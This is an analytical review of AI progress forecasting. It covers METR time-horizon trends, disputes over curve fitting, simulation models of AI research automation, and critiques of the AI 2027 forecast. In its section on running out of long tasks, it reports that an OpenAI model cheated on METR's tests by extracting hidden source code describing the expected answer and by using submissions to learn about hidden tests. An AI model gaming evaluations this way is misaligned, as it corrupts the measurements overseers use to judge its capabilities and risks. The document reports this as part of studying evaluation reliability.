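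Errors in the task lengths tend to exaggerate the longest horizons. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times a task's true length. For lengths estimated by a researcher, the range is a quarter to four times. In data this noisy, the tasks with the longest recorded times are mostly ones whose lengths METR has overestimated. To correct for this, the analysis added more noise, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction is rough, and METR can't rule out a true reduction in the horizon of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

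All the figures in the table lie within the interval of 5 to 66 hours that METR had published for Opus 4.6. The drop from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes is about 0.74 doublings, or 97 days of progress at the rate since 2023. If every model's horizon fell by the same proportion, a projected date would move three months later.

But only the newest horizons fall this much, so the slope changes as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. An increase to 12 hours a year later implies a doubling time of about 97 days, while an increase to 7 hours 11 minutes implies about 122 days.

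### Why the slope is steadier

If METR's human times were all 30% too short, every horizon would be too short by the same proportion, and the line would move down without changing its slope. Many disputed choices, such as how to average several people's times or how to count people who failed, have a similar effect.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous author ErnestScribbler tested such choices with code written almost entirely by AI. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

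An error that grows with task length would change the slope. A researcher who co-wrote METR's original paper argued, writing for METR, that even this would have little effect on the doubling time, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. If METR overstates the length of its longest tasks by a factor of 2.5 relative to its shortest, and the error grows smoothly in between, correcting it would lengthen the doubling time since 2019 from 196 days to about 218.

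The same error distorts the trend more over a shorter range. Between GPT-4o in 2024 and Opus 4.5 in late 2025, horizons rose from about 6 minutes to 320. If the whole 2.5-fold error fell within that range, the doubling time since 2024 would rise from 89 days to about 115. This matters because METR has timed people on only a few of its longest tasks. The METR author credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that errors in the task-time estimates could distort the acceleration seen in 2025. ErnestScribbler couldn't test a related bias, which would arise if METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks.

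A straight line also treats every tenfold increase in task length as an equal increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and uses data from 26 AI models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rose between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

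Some of the rapid growth in 2024 may be due to this easy stretch. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the horizon grew from about 6 minutes to an hour, doubling every 86 days. The easy stretch can't account for all the acceleration, because horizons kept growing nearly as fast over the next year, when the leading models already had horizons above 30 minutes.

### Four curves through the same points

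*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* finds that several shapes of growth fit METR's results about equally well. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, with AI models as the students and METR's tasks as the questions. It then compares how well four assumed shapes for the growth of ability over time predict results left out of the fitting. The four shapes score nearly the same, but their forecasts differ widely.

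| Growth in ability | Mean date for a 125-year horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (a constant doubling time) | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | Almost never reached | |

The linear and quadratic fits give dates ten months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. The intervals are also too narrow, as the author admits, because the calculation treats the recorded human times as exact.

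The author also fitted a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, like the superexponential example in the first section. The estimated date barely moved from the one in the starting assumptions, so the data contained almost no information about it.

A METR staff member replied that most of the alternative shapes would probably fit badly if the data went back to 2019. The author added the older models, and the scores still differed very little. But the longer series has a visible bend that no single smooth curve fits well.

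The longer argument was about the 80% horizon. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so "80% success" can refer to a task of average difficulty or to a randomly chosen task. Suppose a model succeeds 98% of the time on the easier half of one-hour tasks and 30% on the harder half. Its success rate on a random one-hour task is 64%, even if it would manage 80% on a task of average difficulty. The author calculated that the 80% horizon is more than ten times shorter when defined by a randomly chosen task, and accused METR of reporting the more flattering figure.

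METR staff answered that their curve already includes every attempt at every task, so the hard tasks pull it down. For one recent model, the author's method gave 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 5 minutes for a random task, while METR had published 42 minutes. The author accepted that the description of METR's method was wrong, but did not accept that METR's figure was right for a random task.

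A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the difference came from how the author treated tasks with estimated lengths. If the model counts errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, tasks of the same length look more varied in difficulty than they are, and the 80% horizon for a random task falls.

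The two analyses therefore place the 80% horizon anywhere from about one-eighth of to twice METR's figure. The author says the choice of definition moves forecasts by no more than about a year, but the post's dates move by 20 months if the doubling time is constant. Forecasters should treat the level of 80% horizons as much less certain than that of 50% horizons.

### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data support a plateau about as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had reported that such curves put the inflection point far in the future.

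The two groups disagree largely because they measured error differently. METR's regression minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts equally for old and new models. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself. On that scale, missing a 170-minute horizon by 20 minutes counts 16 times as much as missing a 5-minute horizon by all 5 minutes. Their curve therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models.

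Later models have already exceeded this curve's ceiling. An S-curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's original tasks gave horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The ceiling must have been about twice these values, between three and four hours. Eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart. Even the lowest estimate for that model in the March analysis, 5 hours 9 minutes from a slightly different success curve, is above the ceiling.

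Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two causes, which is harder to dismiss:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

"Base" is the ability of the underlying language model. "Reasoning" is the gain from training it to work through problems in steps, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024. Each follows an S-curve, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026 respectively. The two multiply, so a new technology can keep total growth roughly exponential while an older one levels off. In this account, METR's straight line is a forecast that breakthroughs will keep arriving as often as they have.

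This version stays close to METR's line until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is another breakthrough. There are few measurements since July, but the early ones don't show a plateau. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising METR's latest update in November, reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

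A few months of growth can't rule out a plateau that begins slightly later. The exception for breakthroughs also makes the forecast hard to refute, since its supporters could attribute any continued growth to a new breakthrough. Ge and colleagues described both the plateau and continued exponential growth as plausible.

METR objects in general to fitting S-curves because their early part looks exponential, so small differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings. That is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it is not evidence that growth will continue.

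### Running out of long tasks

None of the tasks in METR's enlarged set takes longer than 30 hours. Once a model succeeds at most of them, its estimated time horizon depends on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve beyond those results.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how fragile the result can become. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

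- Counting them as failures, METR's standard practice, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings, or 600 days of progress at the rate since 2023. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on OpenAI's scores on other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend. Relying on the trend is reasonable when judging whether a model is dangerous, but it means forecasters can't use METR's conclusion to test the trend.

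*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) describes METR's attempt to raise the ceiling of its tests. According to Newsroom America, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

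A straight line fitted to coding tasks may therefore be weak evidence about the judgement needed to run a research programme. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. For instance, horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. This suggests that the growth rate may carry over to other fields better than the horizon length does. However, horizons grew much more slowly in Naam's data from OpenAI's internal work, which is evidence against this.

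### A second measure from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, doesn't use task lengths. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, described the method behind it. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks by assuming that

score = σ(α × (C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 4, GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, would score 93%, and the original GPT-4, at 1.60, would score 17%. A benchmark can't separate two models if it is too easy or too hard for both. But models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark link the two on a single scale, which can cover many years.

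Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Capability also predicted METR's horizons fairly well, explaining 85% of the variation in their logarithms. Their conversion formula turns 0.55 units a year into a horizon doubling time of about 125 days, close to METR's 131. The agreement is partly due to their fitting the formula to METR's own horizons.

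They also searched for a change in the growth rate, and this search doesn't depend on that conversion. In the best fit, the change came in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95. The equivalent doubling time for time horizons fell from about 195 days to about 100. METR's data also point to faster growth from 2024, so neither group's choice of tests is likely to have created the acceleration on its own.

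The date of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. When Ho and colleagues ran their search for a break on artificial data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. They attribute the faster growth to reasoning models, but the first came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found evidence of a further acceleration using Anthropic's own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the assessment's finding that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

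The data may cover too short a period to show what kind of change this was. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend, but outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

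Two accelerations within two years fit a smooth superexponential curve, but they also fit a straight line that sometimes changes slope. Growth will keep speeding up if the curve is right, but under the broken line it will stay at the new rate until something else changes. A forecaster has to choose between them based on what she believes caused each acceleration.

### Slope, curvature and distant dates

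For automatically checked tasks, the slope since 2023 is the part of the trend that changes least under refitting. METR's regression gives a doubling time of 131 days, and the Bayesian refit gives 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. With METR's interval of 107 to 161 days, the high end of a one-year forecast of the horizon is about 2.2 times the low end. That range is narrower than the uncertainty in most individual measurements, so a straight line is a reasonable forecast for the next year unless there is good evidence of a coming break.

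Curvature will be hard to detect before late 2027, when the quadratic curve in the Bayesian refit reaches a one-month horizon. The linear curve is at about a fifth of that length then, and reaches one month ten months later. METR's intervals have usually extended about a factor of two in each direction, so results from several models could reveal a gap that large, but only if METR had enough tasks lasting weeks, with reliable human times and scoring that models can't cheat. Until then, the case for an accelerating curve depends on evidence about what would cause the acceleration, such as the feedback that simulations include.

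For distant dates, the forecaster's choice of curve matters at least as much as the data. The linear fit gives a 28-month interval for the date when AI reaches a 125-year horizon. Together, the linear, quadratic and power-law intervals run from July 2028 to October 2033, a span of 63 months, so reporting only the linear interval leaves out more than half of that span. The saturating curve almost never reaches a 125-year horizon.

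## Simulation models of AI progress: structure and sensitivity

Simulation models use equations to represent the possible causes of a bend in the time-horizon trend. One recent model is small enough to check with a calculator, and the larger models share most of its parts.

### A model with eight parameters

METR researcher Thomas Kwa built this model in about 15 hours and described it in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026). He wanted a model that was easier to understand than the 33-parameter AI Futures Model and less sensitive to assumptions about time horizons.

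The model tracks human research labour (L), computation (C), software efficiency (S) and the share of AI research tasks that AI systems can do (f). The modeller supplies forecasts of L and C. Two equations then give S and f. The first is

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β).

The feedback comes from the term L / (1 − f). When AI systems can do half the tasks (f = 50%), people concentrate on the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. Kwa assumes AI systems work fast enough never to delay people, so human labour becomes twice as effective. When f is 99%, it becomes 100 times as effective.

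The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computation, respectively, contribute to research output. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69. With these values, making labour 100 times as effective multiplies research output by only 2.6, because researchers still need computation for their experiments.

The last factor represents diminishing returns. As in the earlier model of compute slowdowns, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. With a β of 0.65, a tenfold gain in software efficiency cuts the growth rate of software efficiency by a factor of 4.5, unless research output rises to compensate.

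The second equation converts effective compute, C × S, into automation:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E)).

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for success rates. E is the effective compute at which AI systems can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly further growth automates the rest. Kwa based the ranges below on other models and his colleagues' answers, and he calls them educated guesses.

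| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's part of that sum | 12% to 35% |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human research labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computation | Grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then more slowly |

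Kwa ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. In the median run, AI systems can do 99% of AI research tasks in the second half of 2032. In most runs, research output grows by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035.

### How much the feedback contributes

The midpoints of Kwa's ranges show where this date comes from. If AI systems could do 37.5% of tasks in January 2026, effective compute has to grow about two-million-fold before they can do 99%. It initially grows 13-fold a year (2.6 × 5). If that rate stayed constant, it would reach the required level in the autumn of 2031.

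A rough step-by-step calculation with the same midpoints gives early 2033. Diminishing returns slow software progress, computation grows more slowly after 2029, and automation only partly offsets these slowdowns. If f in the first equation is held at 37.5%, so that further automation no longer speeds up research, the date moves to late 2033. The feedback from automation brings the forecast forward by only about nine months. With these parameters, the simulation is close to a trend fit that allows for slower growth in labour and computation.

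Kwa's sensitivity test gives a similar result. Labour's share of research output has little effect on the date, because computation and effective labour both grow fast. The date depends most on β and on the speed of automation. Even a β of 0.9 delays the median only to 2034, and 1/v has to exceed 3.6 to delay it to 2036. At a 1/v of 3.6, effective compute has to grow 37-fold to raise automation from 50% to 73%.

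The growth rate of software efficiency, which Kwa fixed, is also uncertain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the computation needed to match GPT-2's performance at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Using 2.5 instead of Kwa's 5 would move the constant-rate date from autumn 2031 to autumn 2033. The lower figure probably understates progress because it omits improvements that help only larger models or only practical tasks. Still, the choice between these two measures of past progress matters more here than whether the model includes feedback.

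Most of Kwa's structural choices delay automation. In his model, AI systems never automate all of the research, and extra work on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of human work on the others. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. But his model is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model and uses its compute forecast, so agreement between the two is weak evidence. Hindcasts can't test the feedback from automated research to AI progress because, as Kwa points out, AI systems did very little AI research before 2025.

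### What the AI Futures Model adds

The AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model at the end of December 2025. Kwa treats AI research as a single pool of tasks, but this model separates coding from research taste. Research taste is the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Automating coding lets a company run experiments faster, and better taste gets more progress out of each experiment.

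The model's first stage ends with an Automated Coder. Coding automation follows an S-curve that would level off at 105%, so AI systems fully automate coding at a finite level of effective compute. The second stage ends when an AI system matches the research taste of the best human researcher, and the third covers what happens once AI systems do all the research.

In the third stage, the feedback may or may not sustain itself. With Lifland's December 2025 settings, research taste alone did not produce self-sustaining acceleration in the median case. Each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the one before, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than taste improved. In 38% of runs, however, each doubling took less time than the last. The same equations can produce runaway growth or a slowdown, depending on parameters that nobody has measured directly.

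The original version linked effective compute to the Automated Coder through METR's time horizon. The project has since added other anchors, but this one still shows how much one parameter, d, can matter. Each doubling of the horizon needs d times the increase in the logarithm of effective compute that the previous doubling needed. A d of 1 gives exponential growth, and a lower value gives superexponential growth.

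The table shows the effect in a simplified case that assumes effective compute grows steadily. The horizon starts at three hours and takes 129 days to double for the first time.

| d | Years to a horizon of one working year | Years to a horizon of 100 working years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.92 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| 1.05 | 4.1 | 8.4 |

Choosing a time horizon threshold 100 times longer for an Automated Coder adds only about four months to the forecast when d is 0.85, but more than four years when d is 1.05. So d also determines how much uncertainty about the required time horizon affects the forecast.

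According to Kwa, changing d in the full model can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The effect is smaller with other settings. In December 2025, replacing Kokotajlo's superexponential curve with a plain exponential moved his date five years later, to 2034. Also shortening the doubling time to about four months brought it forward to 2030. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine d, and METR's data support this view, since they contain almost no information about when a superexponential curve would become infinite.

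### Adding the economy

*GATE* (2025) describes an Epoch AI model that explains where the money for computation comes from, which neither Kwa's model nor the AI Futures Model does. The model has three linked parts. The first converts investment in chips, data centres and research into effective compute. The second uses effective compute to determine which tasks AI systems can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them. The third calculates economic output from human labour, AI labour and capital. Some of this output is then reinvested in AI.

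This loop matters because a trend fit assumes that investment will keep growing, without accounting for whether anyone can afford it. GATE also includes the cost of expanding capacity quickly, energy limits, and bottlenecks from tasks that AI systems can't yet do. It could therefore produce a slowdown after a period in which computation grew faster than the economy.

But GATE's investment path is the one an ideal planner would choose to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. In the standard version, the planner knows the future. Real investors can panic or follow each other into a bubble, so the result shows how much AI investment would be worthwhile rather than how much companies will invest. An optional part of the model adds uncertainty about how much computation is needed for automation, and Epoch expects this uncertainty to reduce investment.

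GATE also leaves out the supply of training data, new tasks that appear as AI systems take over old ones, and technological progress outside AI. An outside review published by Epoch AI praised the model but criticised its use of a single fixed number for how far human and AI work depend on each other, since this could change over time. For example, AI systems might first do routine work for experienced staff, making them more valuable, and later replace them. The reviewer thought many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if the number were allowed to vary.

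The economic loop probably adds little to forecasts of the next two or three years, because companies have already planned most of the spending. It matters more for dates in the 2030s, when AI companies might need a much larger share of the world's output to keep the trend going.

### The argument over superexponential growth

Lifland's main argument for a d below 1 is that an AI system better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If such a system needs only a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

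A thought experiment supports the first step. A human programmer who works 100 times as fast can make 100 attempts at a task in the time one used to take. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and she can tell when she has succeeded, she has an 87% chance of completing the task. Extra speed alone could lift her above 80% on tasks of any length, as long as her chance of success on one attempt doesn't keep falling as tasks get longer.

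His second argument is that an AI system mostly needs more specialised knowledge to go from one-minute to two-minute tasks, while longer tasks depend more on planning, dividing work into parts and correcting mistakes. These skills apply to many different tasks, so an improvement in them could extend the horizon a long way at once.

Critics answer that a task can be long because it has many steps, even if no single step is hard. Suppose an AI system makes one fatal mistake per 100 hours of work on average. Its chance of finishing a task of t hours is e^(−t/100), so its 80% horizon is about 22 hours. Halving the rate of mistakes doubles the horizon, but the horizon stays finite as long as the rate is above zero. If AI companies halve the rate of mistakes at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially at a constant rate.

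This objection is strongest for mistakes that an AI system can't notice or undo. A system that gets better at checking its work could reduce such mistakes faster on long tasks than on short ones. The objection also shows why being better than people doesn't guarantee an infinite horizon. People fail more often on longer tasks too, so an AI system could beat them at every length and still fall below 80% success on the longest tasks.

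The pseudonymous critic titotal, a computational physicist, doubted the argument from skills because AI systems learn from examples, and the internet has many more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long projects. Longer tasks could therefore become harder to learn just when Lifland expects them to become easier.

Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, that doesn't determine when the curve starts to bend or how sharply. The AI Futures Project used a median d of 0.92, partly because a value like 0.7 matched past data poorly. Lifland's intuition was that the bend would become substantial only at horizons of weeks to months, and he thought the formula too aggressive at shorter ones. If he is right, we will learn very little about d from measuring horizons of hours.

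The argument justifies giving superexponential growth some probability, but not treating d as a measured quantity. If changing d moves a forecast by a decade or more, forecasters should report results for several values of d.

### The dispute over AI 2027

The weaknesses of this kind of simulation became public in 2025, after the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems become superintelligent within a few years. *Timelines Forecast* (2025), which supplied the scenario's supporting calculations, forecast when the first superhuman coder would arrive, assuming no government or self-imposed slowdown. A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company can, much faster and more cheaply.

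One method extended the time horizon and then adjusted for AI systems speeding up research. In June 2025, titotal published a long critique based on the forecast's code.

The first criticism was of the superexponential curve, to which each forecaster gave about 40% weight. On this curve, every doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the curve becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. A reader tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035. The original version of the model included no uncertainty about the 10%, although it was one of the model's most important numbers.

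The AI Futures Project replied that a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable AI systems already are. This makes the curve's behaviour less absurd, but it also makes the model harder for outsiders to test, because no one can safely change one input without adjusting the others.

The second criticism concerned the hindcast, in which titotal ran the simulation backwards. The hindcast implied that AI research in 2022 had run at about 0.6 times the speed it would have had without AI, but one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024. The simulated time horizons didn't match past measurements well either.

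This turned out to be a code error. The program was supposed to increase the research speed-up gradually from 1.1 to 8.5. Lifland had meant to interpolate the part above 1, so that halfway to a superhuman coder the speed-up would be

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87.

The program interpolated the whole speed-up instead, which gave √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. The error exaggerated the feedback on the way to a superhuman coder and made the speed-up for past dates fall below 1. Fixing it made the median date nine months later.

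After the correction, the superexponential version fit past horizons much better, but the plain exponential version fit the earliest ones worse. The AI Futures Project admitted that the good fit was partly luck, because nobody there had run the hindcast before publishing.

titotal's third objection was that the model had too many free parameters for the data. METR's series then had 11 points, while the simulation of the time horizon alone had at least six parameters. titotal fitted two curves with three parameters each, and they matched the past almost equally well. One became infinite by 2030. The other gave a horizon of only a few months at that date.

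The AI Futures Project preferred a second, more complicated method, which began with the date at which AI systems would reach a very high score on the RE-Bench benchmark. The project chose a maximum score by judgement and fitted an S-curve to past scores, but the simulation didn't use the fitted curve. Instead, each forecaster entered a separate range of dates. Lifland said the curve had informed those ranges and agreed that the original explanation wasn't clear enough. Using judgement here is reasonable, but a reader could easily have mistaken the ranges for an extrapolation from data.

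The project also acknowledged that a widely shared graph of its forecast hadn't come from the simulation and contained another code error. It noted that the simulation's central path had lower horizons in 2025 than the graph did, so strong results that year would have looked like more support for the real forecast.

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 and said that most of the criticisms didn't make the model bad. Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder in the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after corrections to the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, along with a few smaller ones. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

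Both sides can cite this revision as evidence. In titotal's view, people shouldn't base important decisions on a model without strong theory or successful tests behind it, and this model, whose median moved 27 months under outside review, had neither. Complexity makes the problem worse, because readers may mistake a long list of guesses for scientific precision.

The project's strongest reply is that people can't avoid forecasting AI. Someone deciding whether to spend three years at law school relies on a forecast of AI even if she never states one. On this view, the alternative to modelling is unaided intuition, which contains the same guesses in a form nobody can inspect. A stranger found the interpolation error because the code was public, and no one could have found a similar error in Lifland's unaided judgment.

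This reply justifies building and publishing models, but it doesn't show that their dates deserve more weight than a trend fit's. With Lifland's median parameters and superexponential growth, the old time-horizon method gave a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the newer AI Futures Model gave December 2031. About two years of the change came from weaker feedback before that point, one year from including computation for experiments, one from slower growth in labour and computation, and one from new parameter estimates. The authors said that better modelling had changed their views more than new evidence had. The spread of runs from any one version therefore understates the uncertainty, since the same people moved the date by about five years mainly by improving the equations.

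### Drawing the curve by hand

In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, the blogger dynomight argues that simulation helps when a system follows well-understood rules and those rules have complicated consequences. Climate meets both conditions, since no human could calculate all the interactions between air, oceans and ice. A simulation of how many countries will have nuclear weapons would need rules for the decisions of governments all over the world, and those rules aren't well understood. An experienced forecaster would probably do better there by starting from the past rate and adjusting it.

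dynomight thought that a simulation of AI progress could in principle be useful if it had separate terms for money, computation and algorithms. But the first AI 2027 method mostly projected a single number upwards, and its shape came from the authors' expectations. It would be more honest, dynomight argued, to draw those expectations directly. dynomight therefore drew 50 plausible curves through METR's 80% horizons and counted how many reached each threshold by each year.

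| Horizon | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Curves reaching it by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2028.7 | 2032.3 | 2039.3 | 94% |
| One year | 2029.5 | 2034.8 | 2041.4 | 88% |
| Ten years | 2029.2 | 2037.7 | 2045.0 | 54% |

The method needs no equations, makes its assumptions visible, and avoids the false precision of a single curve. But the drawings don't have to be consistent with each other or with any causal explanation. The 10th-percentile date for reaching a ten-year horizon is earlier than the one for a one-year horizon, presumably because each percentile counts only the curves that reach that threshold. One reader pointed out that people may spread their lines evenly over the possible futures, even if some are much more likely than others. dynomight agreed that the drawings had given acceleration too little probability.

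Recent data support that admission. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of about three hours. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, it will reach a working month in spring 2028, earlier than dynomight's 10th percentile. A straight line through the latest data would have been a useful check on the drawings.

Hand-drawn curves express uncertainty about a single trend almost as well as simulations do, and they are much easier to criticise. But they can't show what would happen if computation grew half as fast, or how strong the feedback must be before progress speeds up by itself. Answering either question requires equations, and answering the second also requires measurements.

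### Measuring the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the feedback must be for AI progress to keep speeding up even if human labour and computation stop growing. They express the strength of each link in the feedback as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%.

Better algorithms change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they also make AI systems more capable, which helps with further research. The strength of the second effect is how much algorithms raise capability, multiplied by how much capability raises the rate of improvement. If the elasticities of the two effects add up to more than 1, progress speeds up by itself; if they add up to less, it slows down unless labour or computation grows.

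Applied to Kwa's equations, the first elasticity is 1 − β and the second is α × v × f. The condition then becomes

α × v × f > β.

Within Kwa's ranges, the left side is at most 0.35 × (1/1.5) × 1, or about 0.23, and β is at least 0.3. His model therefore can't produce self-sustaining acceleration with any of these parameter values, even when AI systems do almost all the research. The AI Futures Model can, mainly because it gives AI systems better research taste as well as more labour.

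Cunningham and colleagues also compared their condition with data, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch now publishes on a finer scale than in Ho and colleagues' paper. Acceleration would sustain itself only if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated a gain of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, based on how much engineers said AI helped them. The feedback was therefore too weak at the time, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

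The 9% is rough, because engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them and estimates of coding uplift vary widely. Research also speeds up less than the engineers do if they have to wait for computation. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, making labour 9% more effective raises research output by less than 2%.

Cunningham and colleagues list several other inputs that could limit the feedback, including data and human judgement about which experiments to run. AI systems might also improve quickly at optimising AI research benchmarks without getting much better at other valuable work. In that case, a simulation could correctly predict faster AI research and still be wrong about the economy.

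METR's October estimate for Anthropic gives a different impression. If the company's pace doubled and AI caused roughly 80% of the speedup, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

Kwa's model can hardly reproduce that figure. With values at the middle of his ranges, AI systems would have to do at least 94% of research tasks to raise research output 1.8 times. Even with the largest α he allows, they would have to do 81%. He estimated that share at 25% to 50% for January 2026, and with the midpoint values it reaches only a little over half by the autumn.

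The conflict nearly disappears at the low end of METR's range. If progress was 1.3 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI systems would have to do about 46% of the tasks under the largest α. METR's central estimate may therefore be too high. Otherwise, labour matters more than Kwa assumes, or AI helps in ways his model leaves out, such as improving the choice of experiments. Naam's data on OpenAI's internal work, where time horizons grew slowly, support a low estimate, though they measure the length of tasks AI systems can complete rather than how fast research advances.

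A twofold acceleration wouldn't show that progress had become self-sustaining, because companies were also adding computation and staff, and AI could give research a single large boost that leads to no further ones. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes self-sustaining progress from such a boost using a reproduction number, similar to the one used for infections. This number compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one generation of AI systems to the next. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, and the number can rise above 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.

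For this reason, a trend fit could miss the start of a self-sustaining acceleration, while a simulation with the wrong parameters could predict one that never happens. Measuring the feedback better would help more than adding parameters. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, data and computation, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI systems.

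## The record so far: AI forecasts checked against outcomes

A few forecasts of AI progress are now old enough to check in part. Nobody can score them on their main subject, the arrival of an Automated Coder, because none exists yet. But they depended on quantities that people have since measured, such as spending, algorithmic efficiency and time horizons. These measurements often show whether an error came from a forecast's inputs, its structure or its link to that event.

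### The biological anchors report

Cotra's 2020 biological anchors method has one of the longest records of any AI simulation. She began with GPT-3, then the most advanced AI model, which had taken about 10²³ calculations to train. She then estimated in several ways how many calculations it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. One estimate counted the calculations that animal brains have performed over all of evolution. Others started from the human brain and varied with how far ahead the system would have to plan, from seconds to years. Cotra weighted these estimates, compared them with projected effective compute, and put the chance of such a system by around 2050 at 50%.

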